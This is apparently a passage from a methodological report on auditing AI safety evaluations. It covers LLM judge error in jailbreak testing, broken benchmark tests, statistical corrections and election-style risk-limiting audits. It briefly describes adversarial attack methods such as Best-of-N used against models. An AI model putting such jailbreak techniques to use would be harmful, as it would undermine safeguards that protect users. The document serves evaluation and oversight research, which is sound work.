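*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most alarming measurements. It examines judges in adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave. Four open models received 100 harmful requests, either directly or with one of several attack methods. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. (The introduction gives 6,442, apparently a slip, since the two batches of labels contain 2,370 and 4,272.) The labellers scored responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted 3 or higher as harmful.

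The paper reports that people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so about 78% of these flags were false alarms. Four other judges then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to direct requests and 58% on another's. Changing the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" would not have helped much. For one model's responses, the chance that a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

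These figures do not mean that half the grades in an ordinary safety test are wrong, because the sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had already graded as harmful. It therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and are easy to grade, and it cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The four judges are also specialised models that are now fairly old. Still, the study shows that a judge can agree well with people on a standard set and do little better than chance on the difficult responses, which are the ones most likely to decide a close verdict.

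Some attacks also multiply false alarms. Best-of-N tries many variations of a request and succeeds if any response is judged harmful, so the judge has many chances to be wrong. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Even a few attempts per prompt have this effect. If the company runs each of its 500 prompts five times and calls a prompt unsafe when any response is judged unsafe, a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 4.9% of prompts, or 24 to 25, for a system that never responds unsafely. That is nearly the entire allowance under the plain rule.

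Judges have done much better elsewhere. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's grades. The person and the judge largely agreed on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a separate sample of 250 responses, a second judge from another company disagreed with the first on 12, but the two flagged nearly the same number. This is modest evidence, with only one annotator and 185 labels, but it suggests that grading is much easier when nobody has tried to distort the responses.

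*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Yang and colleagues tested seven judges, and none had both the fewest missed failures and the fewest false alarms. Most of the reference grades came from other language models, and experts checked 20% to 80% of cases, depending on how much those models disagreed. Any mistakes that the reference models share with the seven judges would make the judges look better than they are.

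The table gives both error rates for two judges whose grades people checked. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares an agent's responses to the same requests with and without a memory of earlier tasks.

| Responses graded | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 194 (13%) | 10 of about 76 (13%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 4 of 83 (5%) | 35 of 772 (5%) |
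| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |

None of these false-alarm rates could apply to the running example. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses would flag about 25 of 500 even if the system were flawless, and the company's grader flagged only 12. The recorded rate limits how high the false-alarm rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't limit the missed-failure rate in the same way, because the 12 flagged responses could be all of the system's failures or only 12 of 40. A company with a low recorded rate should therefore spend most of its effort on finding out how many failures its grader misses.

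### Defective items

A grader can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a wrong grade if the task, the test or the answer key is faulty. Running the grader again then reproduces the error.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Expert engineers had already screened 1,699 problems to select its 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the task did not. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description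 left out, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the full share of flawed problems could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Anthropic's rule-out test for Claude Opus 4.5 used 45 of the harder problems, and regrading two or three would have reversed its verdict. Even at that 16.4% rate, about seven of the 45 would be flawed. The verdict could still be right, because the model may have solved some of the seven anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning contained information about the relevant change from the software's release notes. But the expected number of flawed problems is larger than the number that would reverse the verdict, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

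OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, so they tend to turn up among the problems that models solve. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), found both kinds among the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit.

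The best models by then passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an independent audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault.

An evaluator who knows only that 30% of tasks are broken cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low, because tests that are too strict lower it and tests that are too lenient raise it. The evaluator should count the defects that could reverse the verdict separately from those that could only reinforce it, and compare the first count with the cluster margin.

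### Building grader error into the decision rule

The correction formula gives a single estimate, such as 10 or 17 unsafe responses, with no measure of its uncertainty. The hypothesis test by Feng and colleagues accounts for both that uncertainty and the grader's mistakes.

The tester needs a large set of responses that the judge grades, such as the 500, and a smaller calibration set that both people and the judge label. From the calibration set, the tester estimates m as the rate at which the judge passed responses that people labelled unsafe, and f as the rate at which it flagged responses that people labelled safe.

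The next step is to move the threshold. If the limit on the true rate is L, a system exactly at the limit will have an average recorded rate of

L′ = f + (1 − m − f)L.

If the limit is 5% and the grader misses 30% of failures, L′ is 3.5% with no false alarms and 4.45% with a 1% false-alarm rate.

The recorded rate must then be far enough below L′ that chance is an unlikely explanation. For a 5% risk of passing a system at the limit, it must be lower than the critical value

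t = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where n is the number of responses that only the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the calibration set. Under the square root, the first term is the sampling error in the recorded rate. The other two allow for uncertainty about the missed-failure rate and the false-alarm rate, and they shrink only if people label more responses.

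The table applies the test to the company's 12 flagged responses.

| What the company knows about its grader | Most flags allowed | Verdict with 12 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 16 | Favourable | 5 |
| Misses 30%, no false alarms, rates known exactly | 10 | Unfavourable | 2 |
| Misses 30%, 1% false alarms, rates known exactly | 14 | Favourable | 3 |
| The same rates, estimated from 50 unsafe and 200 safe responses | 12 | Favourable | 1 |
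| The same rates, estimated from 20 unsafe and 100 safe responses | 10 | Unfavourable | 2 |

The last three rows have the same grader and differ only in the amount of evidence about it. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the disadvantage of lacking this evidence, compared with an oracle who knows the grader's error rates perfectly. They prove that, with a large judge-graded set, a tester who has to estimate the rates will always fail more acceptable systems than the oracle would.

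The human labels used for calibration can also reverse a verdict. Reviewers labeled 50 calibration responses unsafe and 200 safe, and the judge wrongly flagged two of the safe ones. If a reviewer relabeled one of those two as unsafe, the estimated false-alarm rate would roughly halve, the limit would drop from 12 flags to 11, and the system would fail. A complete margin for this rule must count changes to the human labels as well as the judge's.

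Feng and colleagues describe the test as guaranteeing, for finite samples, that a system at or above the limit will pass with a probability of no more than 5% plus an error term. They do not put a number on the error term, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes and matters most when n₁ is small. If the calibration set contains ten unsafe responses and the judge catches all ten, the formula treats the judge's missed-failure rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Yet a judge that misses 26% of failures would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations lose precision when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds as a remedy.

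### Whether the judge is worth using

A company that has paid people to label a random sample of responses could also ignore the judge and test the system on the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues work out when the judge helps. For large samples, it does so only if

(1 − m − f)² > [ L²m(1 − m)/p + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

For the company's grader, with m at 30%, f at 1% and a true unsafe rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 1.8. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the human labels alone would give a more powerful test. But failures are rare, so a random sample of 250 responses would contain only about five unsafe ones, far too few to measure how often the grader misses them. With a better grader, one that misses 5% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses, the right-hand side falls to 0.35 and the grader is worth using.

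Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared how many human labels were needed to calibrate a judge and to measure accuracy directly with the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and tested model, and for none on a second benchmark with images. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether calibration would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct measurement. A judge can be accurate by accepting nearly every answer when most answers are right.

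Prediction-powered inference, another family of methods, often failed fewer acceptable systems than Feng and colleagues' own test in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's responses. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's failure rates on the large set and on that sample. Feng and colleagues still prefer their own test, partly because it reports the judge's two error rates, so a tester can see what is wrong with the judge.

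### When the error rates change

All these corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set as on the responses it will grade. That assumption is harder to meet when failures are rare. To collect 50 unsafe responses from a system that misbehaves 2% of the time, the company would have to label about 2,500 responses, so it will be tempted to get unsafe ones from weaker models or deliberate attacks instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with the model, the attack, and the combination of the two.

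In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge flagged 287 of 855 responses (33.6%) from an agent with memory, while the human annotator found 177 unsafe (20.7%). If a tester had measured the judge's error rates on the same agent without memory and used them to correct the 33.6%, the estimate would be 32.0%, which removes only a small part of the error. The correction falls short because the judge's false-alarm rate more than tripled when the agent had memory, even though the requests and the judge were the same.

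In that case the mismatch made the agent look less safe than it was. A mismatch can also let an unsafe system pass. Suppose the company's calibration set suggests that the grader misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. If the company treats those rates as exact, a system can pass with up to 18 flags. If the grader really misses 30% of failures on the tested system, a system with a true unsafe rate of 5% will pass about 21% of the time instead of less than 5%. Overestimating false alarms is just as harmful. If the company allows for a 1% false-alarm rate and the true rate is zero, a grader that misses 30% of failures will pass such a system about 24% of the time.

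Labelling more calibration responses of the wrong kind makes this worse, because the allowance for uncertainty shrinks while the mismatch remains. Feng and colleagues' proof also assumes that the judge's errors are independent across responses. If the judge misses whole groups of similar responses, as the seven judges tended to do with acrostics, the formula understates the uncertainty even when the average error rates are right.

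*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating every pair of judge and tested model separately. A cautious company would also draw the calibration responses at random from the same test and label enough from each type of prompt to detect a type that the judge grades badly. It would still need reliable human labels, which are harder to get for items with no settled answer.

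## Checking a verdict by re-grading a random sample

A company can test a verdict without knowing how often its grader makes mistakes. It draws some of the graded responses at random, grades them again with the best check available, and looks for errors that could have changed the verdict. The margin determines how many responses it has to draw. In the running example under the stricter rule, the margin is 5 and the argument has four steps:

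1. The pass is wrong only if at least five of the 488 responses marked safe are really unsafe.
2. If five or more of them are unsafe, a random sample of 220 will contain at least one with a probability of at least 95%.
3. The company re-graded a random sample of 220 and found no unsafe response.
4. So either the pass is right, or the company drew a sample that it had at most a 5% chance of drawing.

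The company can then confirm the pass at a risk limit of 5%. It does not need to sample the 12 flagged responses, because a false alarm among them only means the system did better than its score.

The argument does not depend on how the errors arose, because the only randomness is in the company's own draw of items to re-grade. It applies equally whether five missed failures are scattered or all come from one style of prompt.

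The argument assumes that the second grade is always right, which is doubtful if a response is ambiguous or the re-grader is prone to the same mistakes as the first grader. Aslam, Popa and Rivest make the same assumption about elections in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, where they suppose that each precinct is "independently auditable" by a procedure that never errs.

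### Risk-limiting audits

Election officials use this reasoning in risk-limiting audits. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe such an audit as a recount in small steps, which stops once there is strong enough evidence that a full hand count would give the same winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported outcome is wrong.

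The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit leaves a wrong verdict uncorrected, though people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final verdict is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 verdicts are wrong before the audit. With a 5% limit, on average at most 0.5 of those 10 would stay wrong. The 90 correct verdicts would not change, because only a full count can overturn a verdict. On average, at most 0.5% of the final verdicts would be wrong.

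The most efficient type is the comparison audit, in which officials draw paper ballots and compare each one with the voting system's record of it. Merced County in California did this after its 2011 mayoral election. The county's system could not report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of all 7,120. The student's count gave the same winner, with a margin of 192 votes. The auditors then drew 198 ballots and read them by hand. All of them matched the software's readings, so the audit confirmed the result at a risk limit of 10%.

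In an AI evaluation, the saved response corresponds to the paper ballot and the recorded grade to the machine's reading. Without the recorded grades, an auditor can still run a polling audit, which estimates the result from the re-graded sample alone. If 12 of the company's 500 responses are unsafe, a standard sequential polling audit of the plain rule would need roughly 300 draws on average, whereas a comparison audit, which uses the recorded grades, needs 93.

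Checking whole batches is also inefficient. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that ONEAudit, a method that compares single cards, would have needed about 1,300.

Before the sample was drawn, Merced posted the software's readings on a website so that anyone could check that they did not change later. Each of the four people present then contributed two digits to the number that started the random draw. Lindeman and Stark also require officials to settle the rules for interpreting ballots in advance. An AI company can likewise publish its list of grades, or deposit it with a third party, before anyone knows which items the auditor will draw. Otherwise it could quietly correct the sampled grades and leave the rest unchanged.

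The list of responses also has to be complete. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) warns that errors in the stated sizes of ballot batches can void the audit's guarantee if they are about as large as the margin. Similarly, if a tester ran 505 prompts and left five unsafe responses out of the log, re-grading all the remaining 500 would not reveal the omission.

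### How many responses to re-grade

Let N be the number of grades that could hide a damaging error, M the margin and s the number of responses in the sample. If exactly M of the N grades are wrong, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

C(N − M, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s responses out of N. This is the hypergeometric formula for drawing without replacement. The company needs the smallest s for which the probability is at most 5%. More than M wrong grades would be even easier to detect.

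Aslam and colleagues wanted election officials to be able to do this on a pocket calculator, and recommend an approximation, rounded up:

s = (N − (M − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/M)).

They prove that it never gives too small a sample, and in their tests it was never more than one too large. For N = 488 and M = 5 it gives 219.05, which rounds up to 220. (The exact formula agrees. A sample of 219 would leave a 5.004% chance of missing all five errors.)

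| Margin | Responses to re-grade if no errors turn up | Share of the 488 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 95% |
| 2 | 379 | 78% |
| 5 (stricter rule) | 220 | 45% |
| 14 (plain rule) | 93 | 19% |

The company might as well re-grade everything if the margin is 1, but re-grading a random sample might take one person a day or two if the margin is 14.

Adding prompts reduces the number of re-grades needed. In the 5,000-prompt version of the test, where the stricter rule gives a margin of 105, re-grading 136 of the 4,880 responses marked safe is enough. The original test, with a tenth as many prompts, needs more because wrong grades in only 1.0% of the responses marked safe would reverse its verdict, compared with 2.2% in the larger test.

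A fixed percentage is a poor substitute for this calculation. Aslam and colleagues criticise laws that require officials to check 1% of precincts whatever the margin. Re-grading 1% of the company's responses that were graded safe means checking five, which would find at least one of five missed failures only about 5% of the time. Even checking 50 would miss all five failures 58% of the time.

Evaluators often report how well people agreed with the judge on a sample, without relating that agreement to a verdict. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with research-integrity norms, three people independently labelled 1,000 of 21,600 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request. The sample was large, and agreement was lowest when the request was covert. The benchmark's two model judges agreed on 96.3% of the responses that both had graded and disagreed on about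 760. Whether that is a lot depends on the margin of the verdict drawn from the benchmark.

The company can reduce the work by first checking all 12 flagged responses. If three are false alarms, the corrected count is 9, the margin under the stricter rule rises from 5 to 8, and the random sample shrinks from 220 to 152. Including the 12, the company re-grades 164 responses instead of 220.

A different sampling plan is better when prompts carry different weights. In the earlier example, 20 weapons prompts counted for 10 points each, and two wrong grades on them could reverse the pass. With a margin of 2, a sample that ignored the weights would need 379 responses. The company can re-grade fewer by checking all 20 weapons responses and a random sample of 89 from the other 468 safe responses, which it can treat as an ordinary test with a margin of 14. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted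 Sampling without Replacement* (2023) gives a more general solution for auditing company accounts, extending the election method to transactions weighted by their reported monetary value.

The formula also works for Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 programming problems with ten runs each. If the model succeeded in exactly 210 runs, 16 of the 240 failures would have to be grading errors to reverse the verdict, so an auditor would need to read 40 randomly chosen failed runs. Given how many faulty tests OpenAI later found in that benchmark, the sample would very likely have included a correct solution that the tests rejected, and the auditor would probably have had to continue.

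### When the sample contains an error

One wrong grade does not show that the verdict is wrong. If four of the 488 responses graded safe are really unsafe, the pass under the stricter rule is still right, but a random sample of 220 has a 91% chance of including at least one of the four. If three are unsafe, the chance is 84%. An audit that confirms a verdict only when it finds no wrong grades will often fail to confirm a correct one.

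The simplest response to finding an error is to re-grade everything. An auditor can decide to do this at any time without increasing the risk of confirming a wrong verdict. The company can also plan for an error by drawing a larger sample. It can then confirm the pass if at most one response was misgraded in a sample of 320 under the stricter rule, or 144 under the plain rule.

The company can't start with the smaller plan and switch to the larger one after finding an error. Suppose it re-grades 220 responses, finds one missed failure, then draws another 100 and finds no more. One error in 320 seems to satisfy the larger plan, but the company would also have confirmed the pass if the first 220 had contained no errors. A wrong verdict could therefore be confirmed in two ways, and with five missed failures the total risk of confirming it is about 8%.

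Modern audits avoid this problem with sequential tests, which remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, build theirs from a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After t draws it has become

M_t = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − C₁)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − C_t)).

Here Xᵢ is 1 if the i-th grade drawn was right and 0 if it was wrong, Cᵢ is the chance that this grade would be right if exactly five of the 488 were wrong, and λᵢ sets the size of the bet. If five or more grades are wrong, every bet is at best fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can stop and confirm the verdict as soon as the stake reaches 20.

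Larger bets end a clean audit sooner. If the auditor bets the whole stake each time, the stake reaches 20 after 220 correct grades, as in the fixed plan, but a single error reduces it to zero and forces a full re-grade. If the auditor bets 80% of the stake, a clean audit takes 256 draws, but an error leaves a fifth of the stake. If the only error comes on the 100th draw, the audit ends after 365 draws with the smaller bets and 488 with whole-stake bets. A company that expects a few missed failures should choose the smaller bets.

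Lindeman and Stark give a simpler rule for elections at a 10% risk limit. If the winner has 4,000 of 10,000 votes and the runner-up has 3,500, the audit can stop after 96 ballots if it finds no errors. Each ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 28 to that number, and each ballot on which it gave the winner a vote meant for the runner-up adds 140. Errors that understated the lead reduce the number, but by less.

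### Verdicts that combine several tests

When a verdict requires favourable results on several tests, the company can audit each at a 5% risk limit without adjusting for the number of tests. If the overall verdict is wrong, at least one of the results is wrong, and the audit of that result has at most a 5% chance of confirming it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the same reasoning for elections with several winners.

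The auditor can sometimes skip the closest test if the verdict would stand even with an unfavourable result on it. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) point out in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* that a government needs only a majority of seats, so an audit doesn't have to confirm every seat that the winning party reports. In New South Wales in 2015, confirming 47 of the coalition's 54 seats would have been enough. With their method, the auditor uses the evidence so far to choose which seat to check next, and some versions gradually reduce the effort put into seats that the party probably did not win.

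In the earlier example of three hacking tests with margins of 4, 9 and 20, where two unfavourable results make the verdict unfavourable, the auditor can decide in advance to check only the tests with margins of 9 and 20. If the verdict is wrong, at least two of the three results are wrong, so the auditor will check at least one of the wrong results.

### GateAudit

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026), a preprint dated 1 December, applies risk-limiting audits directly to AI benchmarks. The method is meant to identify which of several AI agents would solve the most tasks in a fixed set, without running every agent on every task to the end. It names a winner with at most a 5% chance of being wrong about that set. It does not certify that any agent is below a danger threshold.

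GateAudit starts from provisional results that take little compute. On SWE-bench Verified, it stops each run after 40 steps. If the agent has finished by then, the result is final, since a longer limit would not have changed it. Otherwise, the run provisionally counts as a failure, so completing it can only raise the agent's score. GateAudit then picks unfinished runs at random and completes them, using bets like those described above, until the leader is clear. It averages four bet sizes, from 25% to 85% of the stake, to avoid choosing just one.

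Panda also proves a lower bound on the work any such audit must do. A task is pivotal if changing its result alone would reverse the winner between two agents. An audit that skips a pivotal task collects the same evidence whichever way that task came out, so it reports the same winner in both cases and is wrong in one. With a 5% risk limit, it can skip each pivotal task at most 10% of the time, so on average it must check at least 90% of them.

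The same reasoning applies to a safety threshold. With a margin of 1, changing the grade of any one of the company's 488 safe responses would reverse the verdict. An audit that never overturns a verdict without a full re-grade can err only when the verdict is wrong, so it may skip each response at most 5% of the time. It must therefore re-grade at least 463.6 responses on average, and the simple random sample needs 464. No other method could re-grade noticeably fewer unless the auditor already knows something about which grades can be wrong.

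GateAudit uses that kind of knowledge, specifically the fact that finished runs will not change. Panda tested it on the logged runs of 40 models, and it identified the right winner every time. The table gives the share of all runs that each method had to complete.

| Models compared | Runs in total | Random sampling alone | 40-step shortcut alone | GateAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 97.0% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
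| 12 | 6,000 | 75.8% | 44.3% | 38.3% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 45.4% | 24.0% | 16.6% |

With four models, nearly all the saving comes from the shortcut. Sampling didn't help much because the top three runs were so close. The best had solved 384 of the 500 tasks and the next two 379 each. Sampling helps more when there are many models, because it can quickly rule out the weak ones.

The savings in money are smaller because the first 40 steps also cost money. With 40 models, Panda puts the cost at $7,611 for running everything, $6,274 for GateAudit, and $4,060 for random sampling without the shortcut. GateAudit is good value mainly when the short runs already exist.

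To see whether the risk limit holds in the hardest cases, Panda simulated contests between eight agents on 120 tasks with a margin of a single result. Over 500 trials, four versions of the method named the wrong winner 4.6%, 3.2%, 1.8% and 0.2% of the time, all within the 5% limit. (For the first of these, 500 trials can't exclude a true rate slightly above it.)

The shortcut is reliable only if finished runs won't change, and the audit normally does not recheck them. Panda tested this by corrupting some of the 1,043 finished results in the four-model comparison. With 2% of them wrong, GateAudit named the wrong winner in 31.5% of trials. Re-running a random 50 of the finished runs first, and abandoning the shortcut if any result had changed, reduced that to 8.0%, and re-running 100 reduced it to 5.5%. With 150, the check detected the corruption in 94% of trials, and the audit never named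 the wrong winner. The extra runs add about 16% to the cost when nothing is wrong, which seems worthwhile. But Panda notes that a clean spot-check alone does not restore the 5% guarantee, because a few wrong results could remain.

The guarantee also applies only to one set of results. On 18 tasks from another benchmark, AppWorld, the winner among four configurations of one model changed when Panda switched to a different type of GPU.

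For a safety verdict, an auditor would replace the rival agent with a fixed limit. Some elections likewise require a candidate to win more than a given share of the votes. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) converts such a rule into a statement about an average. If the required share is t, a vote for the candidate scores 1/(2t), a vote for anyone else scores 0 and an invalid ballot scores 1/2. The candidate has more than the required share exactly when the average score is above 1/2.

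The company's plain rule allows 25 unsafe responses, so the system passes if more than 474 of its 500 responses, or 94.8%, are safe. A safe response scores 1/(2 × 0.948), or about 0.527, and an unsafe one scores 0. With these scores, the auditor can use the same sequential tests that an election official uses.

### Labelling until the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator may want to estimate the unsafe rate itself and stop paying for human labels once the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary confidence interval is unsuitable for this because checking it repeatedly raises the chance of stopping when it misses the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any point. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) derives them for a fixed collection such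 as the company's 500 responses.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds model judges to this approach. As each item arrives, a program uses the judges' grades to set the probability that a person will label it, then selects it or skips it at random with that probability. An item with a 20% chance of selection counts five times if a person labels it, which corrects for the uneven selection. The judges' grades also reduce the noise in the estimate.

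Judges that are biased or share the same mistakes slow the method down but don't invalidate its intervals, because the intervals rely on the random selection of items for human labelling. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, including one in which all the judges misread the same 8% of items, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. Correction formulas based on a grader's estimated error rates don't have this protection.

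In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate a model's rate of agreement with people with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. That interval would be too wide to check a rate against a 5% limit, although rare outcomes need fewer labels for the same width.

Gao and colleagues also tried having people label mainly the items on which the judges disagreed, but this was markedly worse than choosing items uniformly at random. Labelling the items on which the judges were undecided on average was about as good as uniform selection. The best rule gives more labels to items whose human labels are hard to predict, and the judges' disagreement does not reliably identify those items.

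The method assumes that human labels contain no errors. It also estimates an average over all the items that could have been drawn, whereas a re-grading audit checks the verdict on one fixed set. If an evaluator's rule is a statistical bound on the true rate, the evaluator can use the confidence sequence instead and declare a pass once the whole interval is below 5%.

### Who asks for a re-grade

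An evaluator who re-grades only some verdicts has to decide which ones. For elections, the rules mostly either require a recount when the margin is small enough or let a candidate request one. In Canadian federal elections, a recount is automatic if the top two candidates are within 0.1% of the votes, and Florida sets its limit at 0.5%. Georgia has no automatic recount, but a candidate can request one if the gap is below 0.5%. Of the 4,687 statewide general elections held in the US from 2000 to 2015, 27 led to recounts, and only three of those recounts changed the winner.

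An automatic recount rule applies whichever candidate is ahead. Recount requests normally come from the loser, and every election has a loser with a reason to look for mistakes. An AI developer that evaluates its own system has no such opponent. Its staff have a strong reason to reread the transcripts and look for faulty tests after an unfavourable verdict, but less reason after a favourable one, because they want to release the product.

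Confirming a fail also takes less re-grading than confirming a pass. If the company's grader had flagged 30 responses, the result would be a fail under the plain rule with a margin of 5, and re-grading 13 of those 30 would be enough to confirm it at a 5% risk limit. Confirming a pass with the same margin takes 220 re-grades.

The effect on verdicts can be large. The table compares four policies for 200 hypothetical systems close to a limit, 100 acceptable and 100 not. The first round of grading gives each system the wrong verdict 20% of the time. The last two policies use a second grader that is also wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first.

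| Policy | Unacceptable systems that pass | Acceptable systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No re-grading | 20 | 20 |
| Perfect re-grade of failed systems only | 20 | 0 |
| Imperfect re-grade of failed systems only | 36 | 4 |
| Majority of three imperfect grades for every system | About 10 | About 10 |

In the third row, the 80 unacceptable systems that failed are re-graded, and 16 of them pass by mistake. The number of wrong verdicts is still 40, the same as without re-grading, but 36 of them now favour the developer. If a developer could repeat the process until it got a pass, an unacceptable system would have a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. Even a perfect re-grade would not catch the unacceptable systems that have already passed if the developer uses it only after a fail.

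If every verdict, favourable or not, gets a risk-limiting audit, nobody has to decide which results are close enough to check, since the sample size already depends on the margin. It would also make sense for someone other than the developer to run the audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They call for independent auditors with access to confidential records, and for new reviews after major changes such as a release or a serious incident. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. For graded items, this could mean letting the developer dispute any "unsafe" grade while the auditor also samples the "safe" ones.

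Critics of a verdict could be allowed to choose some of the responses to re-grade. In the Canadian district of Châteauguay–Lacolle in 2021, a candidate who was 286 votes behind pointed to an apparent error in one ballot box and won the recount by 12. A random sample of ballots might have taken much longer to find that box. Aslam and colleagues consider a rule that lets the losing candidate choose some precincts, and advise officials to check those first and then sample randomly from the rest. If a critic picked 40 of the company's 488 safe responses and all were correctly graded, the company would still have to re-grade a random sample of 202 of the remaining 448 to confirm the pass under the stricter rule. That is only 18 fewer than without the critic's checks, because the auditor can't assume that the critic knew where to look.

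## When items cannot be checked one by one

A re-graded sample is evidence about a verdict only if the second grades are right. That is a reasonable assumption for independently verifiable items, meaning items whose reference grade an expert can settle by examining that item alone. The margin depends on the same assumption, because saying that 14 wrong grades would reverse a verdict only makes sense if each item has a right grade.

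Paper ballots mostly meet this condition. The mark is the vote, so an official can read it without further evidence or other ballots. Repeated inspection doesn't change the mark, and a person reading by eye is unlikely to repeat a scanner's mistake. Fuller, Pai and Russell (2024), in *The Decisive Power of Indecision*, note that risk-limiting audits are defined only for elections with a voter-verified ground truth, usually on hand-marked paper. The exceptions, which they put at about 0.5% of ballots, have half-filled ovals, stray lines or other marks that leave the voter's intent unclear.

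Safety items fail the condition more often, and for more reasons.

### When raters disagree

Suppose a user makes an offensive remark and a chatbot changes the subject. Some people would call that response safe because it contains nothing harmful, while others would say the chatbot didn't challenge the remark.

This disagreement turned up in DICES, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, inferred each rater's implicit rules by fitting a simple model to that person's ratings. Some raters consistently marked deflection as unsafe, and some marked follow-up questions about a harmful topic as unsafe. The experts who set the reference grades marked both as safe, but the written policy did not clearly cover either. Other raters misread the task and graded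 the whole exchange, including the user's message, instead of only the chatbot's response.

Raters may disagree because they misread the task, because the policy doesn't settle a question such as whether deflection is acceptable, or because they understand the policy but have different views of what is harmful. Better instructions can fix the first problem and a clearer policy can fix the second, but neither helps with the third. Oesterling and colleagues object that a majority vote, the usual way to combine ratings, treats all three cases alike.

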